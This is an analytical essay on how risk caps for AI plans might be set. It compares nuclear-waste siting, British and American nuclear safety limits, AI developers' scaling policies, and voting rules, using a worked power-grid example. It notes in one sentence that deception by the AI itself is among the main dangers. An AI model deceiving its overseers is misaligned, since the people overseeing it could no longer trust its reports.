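A nuclear waste repository concentrates a small, long-lasting risk in one place for the benefit of a whole country. Economists would usually suggest paying the people who live there. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this approach in a Swiss region being considered for a repository, and published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997).

In 1993 interviewers asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository in their community, and 50.8 per cent said yes. The interviewers then repeated the question with an offer of annual compensation from the Swiss parliament, worth between about $2,200 and $6,500 per person. Support fell to 24.6 per cent. When the interviewers raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

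Frey and Oberholzer-Gee conclude that the money crowded out a sense of civic duty. People who were willing to accept a burden for the country's sake were less willing to accept it for money. Another explanation is that a large payment suggests a large danger, but few respondents said they saw this connection. The answers were hypothetical, and the same people heard both questions, so some may have refused the money to look principled. Still, acceptance fell by half, which is hard to attribute to these limitations alone.

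Respondents could decide only on the site and the payment, because the federal safety authority set the limit on radiation doses. The actual project in the region, at Wellenberg, failed when voters in the canton of Nidwalden rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002. The Swiss parliament then passed a nuclear energy law that removed the cantons' veto.

### With and without a veto

Finnish law gives a municipality an absolute veto over a nuclear facility on its territory. In January 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept a repository for spent fuel, and parliament approved the project the following year by 159 votes to 3. The municipality had negotiated local benefits with Posiva, the company responsible for the waste, but not the permitted radiation dose. The benefits included the lease of a manor house and a loan for a new home for the elderly. The Finnish nuclear regulator had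 to give a favourable preliminary safety assessment before the government could approve the project, and the municipality could then accept or refuse.

Sweden also normally required the municipality's consent, though its government could override a refusal in exceptional cases. Two municipalities, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, competed to host the repository. In 2009 they agreed with the nuclear industry on a package of local investment worth up to 2 billion kronor, with three-quarters going to the municipality that was not chosen. A payment for bearing the risk would have given more to the host. This let the industry support both places without appearing to buy consent from either, which may be why it avoided the Swiss reaction. Both municipalities could also use money from a national waste fund to examine the industry's plans. Östhammar's council approved the repository in 2020, and the government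 approved it in 2022. Here too, the deal did not cover the regulator's risk limit.

In the United States, Congress decided in 1987 to study only one site for storing nuclear waste, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The law offered the state $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if it gave up its right to object. Nevada never took the money. Its governor objected in 2002, and Congress overrode him within months. In 2010 the federal government moved to withdraw the licence application. Congress stopped funding the project, and no spent fuel has been stored there.

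Nevada gained some say in the level of risk through the courts, after having none through bargaining. The EPA had required the repository to meet its dose limit for 10,000 years. Nevada and others sued, and in 2004 a federal appeals court struck down that period because scientists advising the government had found that doses might peak much later. The EPA then extended its standards to a million years.

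A veto changes what happens if the parties fail to agree. If Eurajoki had refused, it would have had no repository, so Posiva had to offer terms the council preferred to having none. When Nevada refused, Congress could still legally impose the repository, so the state had little to bargain with and good reason to fight in court.

Comparing three countries can't establish that the veto explains the different outcomes, because the sites also differed in other ways. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, with the jobs and familiarity they bring, while Nevada had no reactors and its residents remembered decades of weapons tests. The Wellenberg project also failed, even though voters there had the power to refuse it. A veto seems to make agreements more durable but not more likely.

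### What carries over to AI plans

In all the waste cases and most of the American rules, public authorities kept control of the level of risk and let the parties negotiate other matters. The equivalent for the grid would be to fix a cap on ε and let the parties bargain over which district gets the new line, how far bills fall and who inspects the equipment. These cases are evidence of what governments are willing to delegate, but they don't establish that bargaining over the level of risk goes wrong. The drinking-water committee did bargain over levels, and its trouble came afterwards, in keeping the parties to the deal.

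The Swiss survey is more of a problem for the calculations on the grid. When the operator paid the customers to accept more risk, the solver added the money to their other gains. That doesn't work if half the supporters of a plan would stop supporting it once it came with a payment. Whoever asks people for their preferences would have to ask about each plan and payment together, and ask some people about the same plan without a payment.

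Vetoes carry over to AI plans only where the danger is confined to a particular place. A repository lies in one municipality and a power line in one district, so a law can name who must consent. An AI plan that acts on computer networks or a national economy may put everyone at risk. If every exposed group had a veto, the most fearful one would determine the outcome, much as the most pessimistic model did under worst-case bounds.

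The harms in these cases were also fairly well understood, and negotiators still missed some. One EPA committee, with members from the car, oil and renewable-fuel industries and from environmental groups, negotiated a rule for cleaner petrol. Refiners met the standards by using an additive that motorists later blamed for headaches and dizziness. The additive, a possible carcinogen, also turned up in groundwater. A solver would also have failed to account for these harms if no model included them.

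A committee of human delegates that needs almost three years to reach agreement can't approve plans that run for a week. It could at most settle terms that many plans share. A solver would be faster, and people could inspect its bargaining weights, whereas the influence of a well-funded trade association is hard to measure. But the negotiators in Kerwin and Langbein's interviews said that they had learned mostly from one another, and they valued the chance to affect the result. Stakeholders who submit their preferences and receive an ε would have neither experience, so there is little reason to expect them to be as satisfied, even if the solver found the same deal a committee would have reached.

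## Risk limits fixed by regulators or developers before bargaining

A cap limits the stakeholders to plans with a risk at or below a chosen level, ε. How the cap affects their final bargain depends on its level and on the rule the solver follows.

### What a cap does to each rule

The table shows the risk level that each rule picks for the grid as a regulator tightens the cap.

| Rule | No cap | Cap 0.60% | Cap 0.30% | Cap 0.10% |
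|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Nash | 0.44% | 0.44% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.56% | 0.46% | just under 0.30% | 0.10% |
| Maximum sum | 1.00% | 0.60% | 0.30% | 0.10% |

A cap of 0.30 per cent binds under the Nash rule because the product of gains is still rising at that level, and the solver would choose a riskier plan if the cap allowed one. The cap lowers the operator's gain from £6.67 million to £5.48 million and raises the customers' gain from £1.33 million to £1.49 million. Doubling either side's bargaining weight would still give 0.30 per cent, so an operator that wants more risk has to lobby the regulator instead of the solver's designers.

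A cap of 0.60 per cent has the same effect as a search that finds no plans above that level. The Nash choice does not change, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice falls because the operator's best possible outcome is worse. A regulator who sets a loose cap, expecting the parties to settle well below it, may therefore change the deal unintentionally.

If the cap is below 0.25 per cent, all four rules choose the cap, because both sides would prefer more risk. With a cap of 0.10 per cent, the customers gain £1.30 million, £200,000 less than at their preferred level. A regulator could still defend such a cap if it protected people outside the bargain, or if the customers had underestimated the harm.

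Caps matter more when the operator can pay the customers, because the two sides then choose the highest risk level available. The 0.60 per cent cap had no effect on the Nash choice without payments, but with payments it determines ε under every rule.

### Each plan, or the average of a draw

Suppose the search has found just two grid plans, at 0.25 and 1 per cent, and the cap is 0.30 per cent. If the cap applies to each plan, only the safer one survives. If it applies to the average, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the riskier plan a one-in-31 chance of running, for an average risk of 0.27 per cent. (The Nash rule picks the safer plan outright.)

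Before the draw, this lottery is no riskier for residents than a single plan at 0.27 per cent. After an unlucky draw, they live for a year under a plan with more than three times the permitted risk. This matters less if the solver draws often. If plans run for a week, the riskier one would run for one or two weeks in a typical year, and the yearly risk would stay close to the average, but if a plan runs for decades, one draw decides the risk for a generation. A cap on each plan therefore seems safer for long-running plans. It is also easier to enforce, since an inspector needs to check only the running plan's certificate.

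### Britain's three bands of risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, caps risk and imposes a further duty below the cap. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe three regions of risk in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable.

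The upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. For both groups, the broadly acceptable region is a risk of about 1 in a million or less. The workers' limit was roughly the highest risk that people in dangerous but ordinary jobs tolerated. The public's limit is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them. A single ε for the grid would not distinguish a lineman, who is paid to work near live cables, from a family living beneath them.

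With a plain cap, the operator and customers could settle exactly at the limit. In the middle region of the British scheme, the operator would still have to make any further reduction in risk that was reasonably practicable, even if the customers were willing to forgo it for lower bills.

HSE's own officials wrote the scheme and published the first version in 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Some people thought that public discussion of such risks would only provoke objections to things nobody was really bothered about. HSE replied that many people were bothered and ought to have an accurate account of the risks.

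HSE later extended the scheme beyond nuclear power. According to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the consultation drew just over 150 responses, many of them on behalf of several organisations, and most comments were favourable. That is a small number of responses for limits that apply to a whole country's industry, though anyone could have objected. According to its own guidance, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator, still treats the tolerability of risk as central to its decisions.

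A fixed cap can turn out to permit a very different amount of danger as knowledge changes, as happened with the dose limits for radiation workers. According to King's College London's *Concepts of Risk*, regulators in 1985 allowed a yearly dose of 50 millisieverts. From data published in 1977, they expected that dose to give about one worker in 1,600 a fatal cancer, which was within the limit of 1 in 1,000. Scientists later reappraised the evidence, and the dose limit is now 20 millisieverts, which the University of Glasgow puts at an average risk of death of 1 in 1,300 a year over a working life. On those figures, a given dose is about three times as dangerous as regulators had believed, so workers at the old limit would have faced a yearly risk of about 1 in 500. The tolerated level of risk stayed the same throughout, but the model used to estimate the risk from each dose was wrong.

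### The American nuclear safety goals

American regulators took much longer to pick a number. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear hazards without defining it, and for decades officials approved reactors on engineering judgement. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2025, notes that officials did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?"

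After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called for numerical safety goals, and in 1980 it proposed a set. Most of its rules had two numbers, an upper limit and a lower goal. The committee based them on comparisons with risks that people already lived with. Pollution from a coal plant was estimated to kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. The committee therefore proposed a limit for nuclear power of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and a goal of fewer than two. Even when risks were below the goals, it wanted operators to keep making improvements that cost less than $1 million per cancer death averted, or $5 million per early death averted.

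The industry proposed its own limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested a yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed person. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute favoured an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Two engineers at General Atomics, a reactor company, offered a choice of two limits for accidents with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 per reactor. One allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other 0.1, a thousandfold difference.

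The commission held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and issued its final policy in August 1986. The policy's first goal is that the average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. Those accidents killed roughly one American in 2,000 each year, so the limit amounts to about one in two million a year. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths.

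The commissioners argued that 0.1 per cent was low enough for neighbours to have no special concern about the plant. Many industry commenters had wanted 1 per cent. The commissioners also acknowledged that a risk above 0.1 per cent would not necessarily be significant, so they chose the figure partly because it was comfortably small.

These goals are weaker than a cap. The policy statement was not a regulation, though it influenced later decisions about which improvements to require at existing plants. The commission said the goals should not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. In 1987 the advisory committee recommended using the goals to judge whether the regulations were adequate, not to judge particular plants, and the commission supported this.

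The committee also proposed separate limits on how often fuel melts and on the chance of a large release once it has melted. It did so because it doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years, given earthquakes, sabotage and combinations of failures. A grid regulator could similarly cap the chance of a live line falling at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a fallen line staying live at 1 in 100. Together these limits would cap the chance of a line falling and staying live at 1 in 100,000, and engineers could test each part separately.

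### Limits that depend on the number of deaths

The American goals do not account for how many people an accident would kill. The advisory committee pointed out that even the cancer goal, which refers to a population, limits individual risk. It permits the same risk per person near a city as in the countryside.

Societal risk curves show, for each number of deaths, how often accidents kill at least that many people. Regulators draw a limit line across the chart, and a plant fails if its curve rises above the line at any point. F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed an early criterion of this kind in 1967, though he measured consequences by the amount of radioactive iodine released. HSE later suggested one point for such a line, where the risk is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

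The slope of the line reflects how much weight a large accident gets compared with many small ones that kill the same number of people in total. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts the same as 1,000 accidents that kill one each. The American advisory committee wanted to give large accidents slightly more weight and proposed raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that kills 1,000 people would then count as about 4,000 separate deaths.

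In a solver, such a line becomes a series of caps on probability, one for each size of accident. Suppose the line permits a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that injures at least one person, and the permitted chance falls in inverse proportion to the number injured. Two grid plans may both have an ε of 1 in 1,000, but one endangers a single lineman and the other a thousand residents. The first plan is within its limit, but the second exceeds its limit a thousandfold, because the permitted chance of an accident that injures a thousand people is only 1 in 1,000,000 per year.

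Dalrymple and colleagues argue that quantitative safety assessments would let society use such a curve to mandate a clear level of safety. In his 2024 call, Dalrymple proposes adapting these curves to high-stakes AI. This seems feasible for the grid, where engineers have records of small accidents and some understanding of large ones. It is much harder for a catastrophe that could kill everyone. Scaling HSE's point proportionally to eight billion deaths gives a permitted probability of about one in 800 billion a year, and no world model could support a certificate that precise. A regulator would have to choose a weaker limit for the worst outcomes or forbid any plan that could plausibly lead to them, and nuclear practice offers little guidance on that choice.

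### Accountability, thin knowledge and capture

A regulator that sets a cap can be held to account in ways that a solver's designer usually can't. The American commissioners published drafts, answered comments and put their names to the result. Their goals also applied to every reactor operator, so no company could gain an advantage by tolerating more risk than its rivals.

But the risk figures regulators use are often less certain than they look. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, compared two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same reactor design and owner. One plant's calculated accident risk was about 13 times the other's, until a recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two. Under a strict cap, a plant could pass or fail because its analysts changed their method.

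American regulators handled some of this uncertainty by using average estimates of risk and showing the range around them. They left sabotage out of the safety goals because they had no basis for measuring it. The same omission would be serious for AI plans, since deliberate misuse, and possibly deception by the AI itself, are among the main dangers. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes a broader approach, in which the three regions apply even to risks that nobody can quantify, and recognises that society may want to control poorly understood threats more tightly. A solver can't apply that judgement until someone turns it into a number or a prohibition.

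Regulators may also come to serve the industry they oversee, which political scientists call capture. The American drafts give some reason to suspect this. The 1982 version called for risks to be as low as reasonably achievable, with a cost-benefit test for improvements beyond the numerical guidelines. The 1983 version applied the test mainly to plants that missed the goals, and the final policy dropped both the test and the numerical limit on core melts. However, industry pressure alone doesn't explain the changes. The advisory committee had worried that cost-benefit analysis would dominate decisions, and the commission kept the 0.1 per cent figure when the industry asked for 1 per cent. The commission also narrowed the area for the cancer goal from 50 miles around a plant to 10, which made the goal stricter because the commission could no longer average the risk over so many distant people.

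### Limits that AI developers write for themselves

Companies that build general-purpose AI models currently choose most of their own risk limits. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of the most advanced models, who can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from these models. Signatories recognise that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art safety methods. They also commit to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, judge whether the model meets them, and decide whether to go ahead.

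Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how such a limit can depend on competitors. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this commitment. The July 2026 version explains that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, which could leave the world less safe.

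The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which becomes more likely the longer it delays.

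In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it does. If a competitor only adopts a better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. An April revision added that the company may pause in other cases too.

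None of this gives the solver a value for ε. The policy calls for a "strong argument" that certain attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, and someone would have to translate those words into a probability. The company also aims for its models' benefits to the world to outweigh their downsides. That aim resembles the maximum-sum rule, which gave a risk of 1 per cent on the grid and no gain for the customers.

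Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause but didn't lower any existing safeguard. The employee who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if others didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post replies that if the policy was conditional on other companies, Anthropic could have said so from the start, and that making an unconditional promise conditional is a massive change.

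Later developments in 2026 left the choice with the companies. In a September accord with President Trump, several leading developers, including Anthropic, committed to police themselves. In October, Anthropic announced that it would produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to a particular danger. He also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties. The pause shows that a developer will sometimes delay releases and training when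 its written policy doesn't require it, although Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long.

### Whether developers should choose the number

Developers know their systems better than anyone else and can act quickly. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after version 3.0, partly because its threshold for automated research had proved hard to define. The American nuclear safety goals took seven years to go from the advisory committee's first recommendation to the final policy, and an AI threshold that nobody could correct for that long would be of little use. But a company that can revise its policy quickly can also relax a limit just when it becomes hard to comply with. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to represent long-term public benefit. Outsiders can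 comment on the company's risk reports but have no vote on the policy.

The main objection is that developers profit from risks that partly fall on others. On the grid, an operator choosing alone would accept a 1 per cent risk of an accident. If the law made it pay a fraction f of the customers' expected harm, its gain would become 10√x − 6fx, and it would still choose 1 per cent until f exceeded five-sixths. Even if it paid for all the harm, it would choose 0.69 per cent, well above the customers' best level of 0.25 per cent. The operator would choose 0.25 per cent only if an accident cost it £1 billion, compared with the £600 million of damage to customers.

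Starr made the best case for relying on the industry's self-interest. A serious nuclear accident destroys an expensive plant, so he thought that protecting the investment might often require more safety than the public demanded. He still wanted the regulator to set standards for whatever protects the public but not the plant, such as containment buildings and remote sites, and to check that companies acted in their own interest. An AI developer also has a lot to lose from a disaster, but misuse of its model can injure members of the public without damaging its data centres. Starr's exception would therefore cover much of the risk from AI.

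Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. He hopes that responsible practices at one company will spread to others through competition for staff and customers. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, which is a poor trade if even the best company's standards are "woefully inadequate".

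A developer's knowledge is a good reason to have it estimate the risk, but does not by itself justify letting it decide how much risk is tolerable. Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers to demonstrate safety above certain thresholds of risk or capability, but a public body could still set the required level. The nuclear industry supplied much of the expertise for the American goals, but the commissioners chose the figure.

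Anthropic's argument about competition also supports an outside cap. The company says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties oversaw all relevant developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards, because developers under a strict national cap could fall behind foreign rivals. This is less of a concern for a regulator setting ε for a regional grid, since customers can't easily buy electricity from a country with looser limits.

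## Risk limits set by public deliberation or vote

Voters could choose the cap on ε instead of leaving it to a regulator or a developer. The simplest way is to ask each voter for a preferred level of risk and take the median.

### One limit, one median

Suppose the grid's operator, its customers and its neighbours have one vote each. The neighbours live beside the lines but buy their electricity elsewhere, so they bear some of the risk without any of the benefit and want ε to be zero. The customers want 0.25 per cent and the operator wants 1 per cent, so the median is 0.25 per cent.

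In the 1940s the economist Duncan Black showed that the voters' median choice beats every alternative in a majority vote if each voter has one favourite level and likes other levels less the further they lie from it on either side. The customers and the neighbours would vote down a proposal of 0.44 per cent, and the customers and the operator would vote down one of 0.10 per cent.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that nobody gains by lying about their favourite level when the median vote sets the limit. The operator could claim to want 5 per cent, or 0.30 per cent, and the median would not change. If it claimed to want less than 0.25 per cent, ε would fall, moving further from the level it wants. An average of the three votes would be easier to manipulate. The average is 0.42 per cent, and customers could pull it down to 0.33, closer to their real favourite, by pretending to want zero.

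Moulin also showed that a designer can add fixed votes that belong to nobody without giving anyone a reason to lie. Two fixed votes at zero would lower the grid's median to zero, in effect letting the most cautious party decide. In a large electorate, a designer could place the fixed votes so that four in five voters would have accepted a risk of ε or more, which makes the vote more cautious than a bare majority would.

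The outcome of bargaining depends on how much each side gains or loses, so people can gain by exaggerating those amounts. The median vote doesn't depend on them. If the operator's savings really did grow in direct proportion to risk, the Nash level would rise from 0.44 to 0.56 per cent, but the vote would still give 0.25. A vote can therefore block changes that would benefit one side much more than they would hurt the other. For example, moving from 0.25 to 0.36 per cent would cost the customers £60,000 and earn the operator £1 million, but the customers would vote against it unless the operator paid them.

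The result under both methods depends on how seats are allocated. Splitting the customers into two groups lowered the Nash level to 0.36 per cent but left the median unchanged. If two more firms with the operator's interests each got a vote, the median would rise from 0.25 to 1 per cent.

### Several limits at once

Black's result requires the options to lie on a single scale. A regulator may want one limit for accidents that injure a lineman and another for accidents that injure a thousand residents. With two limits, majority votes can cycle, so that one pair of limits beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

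Suppose the operator cares only about cost, and preventing large accidents costs more than preventing small ones. The linemen mostly fear small accidents, the kind that usually hurts them, but would welcome any extra safety. The residents fear large accidents and otherwise want low bills.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Loose on both | Strict on small accidents | Strict on large accidents |
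| Linemen | Strict on small accidents | Strict on large accidents | Loose on both |
| Residents | Strict on large accidents | Loose on both | Strict on small accidents |

The operator and the linemen prefer strictness on small accidents to strictness on large ones. The linemen and the residents prefer strictness on large accidents to looseness on both. But the operator and the residents prefer looseness on both to strictness on small accidents, so whichever package wins, two of the three voters would rather have a different one.

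The order of the votes then decides the outcome. An operator that controlled the agenda would first have the voters choose between the two strict packages. The package that is strict on small accidents would win that round and then lose to the operator's favourite.

Voting on each limit separately avoids the circle. The operator and the residents outvote the linemen on small accidents, and the linemen and the residents outvote the operator on large ones, so only the limit on large accidents is strict. This result is stable as long as nobody may propose changing both limits together, because the operator and the linemen would both prefer a strict limit on small accidents only.

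Voting is harder with the societal risk curves that Dalrymple's programme hoped to elicit, because a curve sets a limit for every size of accident. One solution is to fix the shape of the curve first, for example by letting the permitted frequency fall in proportion to the number of people injured, and let the public vote only on its height. The height is a single number, so it can be set at the median vote. But whoever fixes the shape has already decided how much worse one large accident is than many small ones.

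### Minorities who bear the risk

The median can also leave a minority badly exposed. If every injury on the grid fell on the neighbours, the customers would have no reason to want less than 1 per cent, and they and the operator would outvote the neighbours.

Markus Brill's ARIA-funded team has studied how a vote could prevent this. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from that project, examines which options a society should consent to when each voter ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The vote produces a list of permitted options, and someone chooses among them later. On the grid, the public could set the list this way, and the solver could bargain over the options on it.

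Dong and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting an option: too few people accept it, it is disproportionately bad for some minority, or a decisively better option exists. To protect minorities, they adapt Moulin's idea that a group's power to block should grow with its size. A group of 20 per cent of voters can block an option if none of its members accept the option and they all prefer more than 80 per cent of the others to it. A refined version measures the group's size relative to the option's supporters instead of the whole electorate. This makes unpopular options easier to block and ensures that every remaining option has the support of at least half the voters.

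In the grid example, suppose 80 customers and 20 neighbours have one vote each. The customers accept any risk up to 1 per cent, because they would be no worse off than with no deal, and the neighbours accept nothing above 0.05 per cent. There are a quarter as many neighbours as customers, so under the refined version the neighbours can block the riskiest quarter of the range up to 1 per cent, which is everything above 0.75 per cent. This gives them some protection but still allows a risk 15 times the highest they accept.

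The protection also depends on the list of options. If the developer adds plans with risks between 1 and 2 per cent, which nobody would accept, the neighbours' worst quarter begins at 1.5 per cent, and they can no longer block anything the customers accept. Adding bad plans to the list helped the operator under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule too, so a public vote of this kind would need someone independent to decide what goes on the ballot.

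Adding the rule about decisively better options has the opposite effect. Dong and colleagues rank any option that everyone accepts above any option that someone rejects. Everyone on the grid accepts levels up to 0.05 per cent, so only those levels would remain, and the 20 neighbours would set the cap for everyone. A single neighbour could do the same, and could lower the cap further by claiming to accept less. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful and leave the incentives to later work. I think their third reason suits choices such as those between two chatbot answers better than it suits a scale of risk, where everyone will often accept the safest levels even though they are of little use.

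They tested their methods on five datasets, none of which concerned a numerical risk level. One came from a survey in which 301 people considered who should receive a donated kidney. In 37 of the 60 cases built from that survey, a simple majority threshold let through at least one option that a minority should have been able to block. Minority protection on its own let through at least one option that most voters rejected in every case.

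### When stakeholders only say yes or no

Most people can say whether a proposal is acceptable, even though few can state a utility function. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), co-written by Paul Goldberg, another member of Brill's team, gives an algorithm that uses such answers to look for a lottery over plans that every stakeholder accepts. The algorithm takes one plan a stakeholder accepts and one she rejects, and proposes mixtures of the two until it finds the point where her answer changes. From a handful of these points, it can work out all the mixtures she would accept. It then either finds a mixture that everyone accepts or proves that none exists. If none exists, Choo and colleagues recommend changing the menu, for example by adding a safer plan.

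*Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) considers the case where no mixture of options suits everyone. In one example, a developer has a cautious chatbot that gives harmful replies to 0.1 per cent of risky prompts but refuses 15 per cent of harmless requests, and a permissive one that gives harmful replies to 0.9 per cent and refuses 3 per cent. Sending 55 per cent of conversations to the cautious version satisfies both a safety team that allows 0.5 per cent harmful replies and a customer who allows 10 per cent refusals. If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3 per cent, at least 75 per cent of conversations must go to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows at most 58 per cent.

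Teh and Goldberg propose choosing the mixture that violates the requirements least. They measure each violation by how far the mixture is from one the stakeholder would accept, because yes-or-no answers don't show how much a violation matters to anyone. They can also give extra weight to the largest violations. In the chatbot example, any extra weight puts the compromise halfway between the two limits and sends two-thirds of conversations to the cautious version. Harmful replies then come to 0.37 per cent, above the regulator's limit.

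The method treats the regulator as another stakeholder whose demands can be relaxed. A cap in the sense used for the grid would have to stay outside the calculation, and the customer would have to accept 12 per cent refusals. The method seems better suited to negotiable wishes.

### What a citizens' assembly could decide

Most voters would have no considered view on whether a power grid should run at 0.25 or 0.44 per cent. A citizens' assembly gives a small group time to form one. Organisers usually write to thousands of randomly chosen households and draw members from those who reply, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. For Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, the organisers sent 30,000 letters and ended up with 108 members. They also matched members to the public on how worried they were about climate change, since worried people would otherwise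 have been more likely to come. Over six weekends, members heard from experts and campaigners, discussed the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, and voted by secret ballot.

*Supercooperation*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a workshop where participants heard that assemblies work because members think the issue over, listen to each other and revise their opinions. On this account, AI is more useful for strengthening those discussions than for imitating a bigger group. Participants also heard about a project in which an AI moderator interviewed 81,000 people worldwide. Interviews on that scale could show how widely opinions about risk vary, but the interviewees would not have debated the issue with each other first.

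A small assembly gives only an imprecise estimate of the public's median preferred risk level. Even if 100 members are drawn perfectly at random, their median can fall between about the 40th and 60th percentiles of the public's preferred levels. This hardly matters if most people want something close to 0.25 per cent, but if their answers range from one in a thousand to one in a million, one assembly could easily choose a limit several times higher than another's.

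On the grid, an assembly could decide at any of three points. Setting the cap is the most natural choice, because one cap can apply to many plans and the members need to meet only occasionally.

An assembly could also choose the bargaining weights. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public should decide how much weight each group's preferences get, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts. They want to prevent developers from overriding public input with technical arguments. But members who understood the asymmetric Nash rule could choose the ε they wanted and work backwards to the weights that produce it. To get 0.30 per cent, they would set the operator's weight at about a fifth of the customers'. No weights would bring ε below 0.25 per cent, so an assembly that wanted a safer grid would still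 need a cap.

Finally, the assembly could approve or reject the chosen plan, much as the stakeholders do in the weighted vote at the end of the 2022 draft. This gives the assembly less control than it seems to. Suppose the operator, customers and neighbours vote yes or no on a plan with a risk of 0.99 per cent, and get nothing if a majority rejects it. The customers would be about £30,000 better off with the plan, so they and the operator would approve it. When the same three groups voted on which level to choose, they chose 0.25 per cent. Whoever writes the proposal can take almost everything the median voter stands to gain, unless the voters can credibly threaten to hold out for a better plan.

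Dalrymple has suggested that an assembly could hold bargaining power itself. It would then have to report how much it likes each plan, and would face the same temptation to exaggerate as any other bargainer.

The public affected by a regional grid is easier to identify than the public affected by AI that could endanger people everywhere. For such AI, Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global citizens' assembly. The essay says this would be the right move if there were a few years to reduce the risks, but that much time may not be available.

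### What anyone has asked the public so far

Aviv Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation, which ARIA also funds, describes its project as designing and coordinating deliberative processes that define formal safety specifications for advanced AI. It also studies, for ARIA, how to build democratic accountability into AI companies. The team has designed or led more than 30 deliberative processes for governments and public utilities, but it doesn't appear to have published a specification or risk limit from any of them.

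Ovadya and several colleagues earlier wrote *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024), which sets out milestones for organisations that want to hand more of their decisions to the public. It describes Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps.

Participants in public exercises of this kind have considered AI risks without being asked what level of risk, ε, they would tolerate. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* reports that the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, had a representative sample of the public vote on which AI risks developers should test for. The resulting list of priorities shows which risks mattered most to voters, but not whether they would consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of any of them too high.

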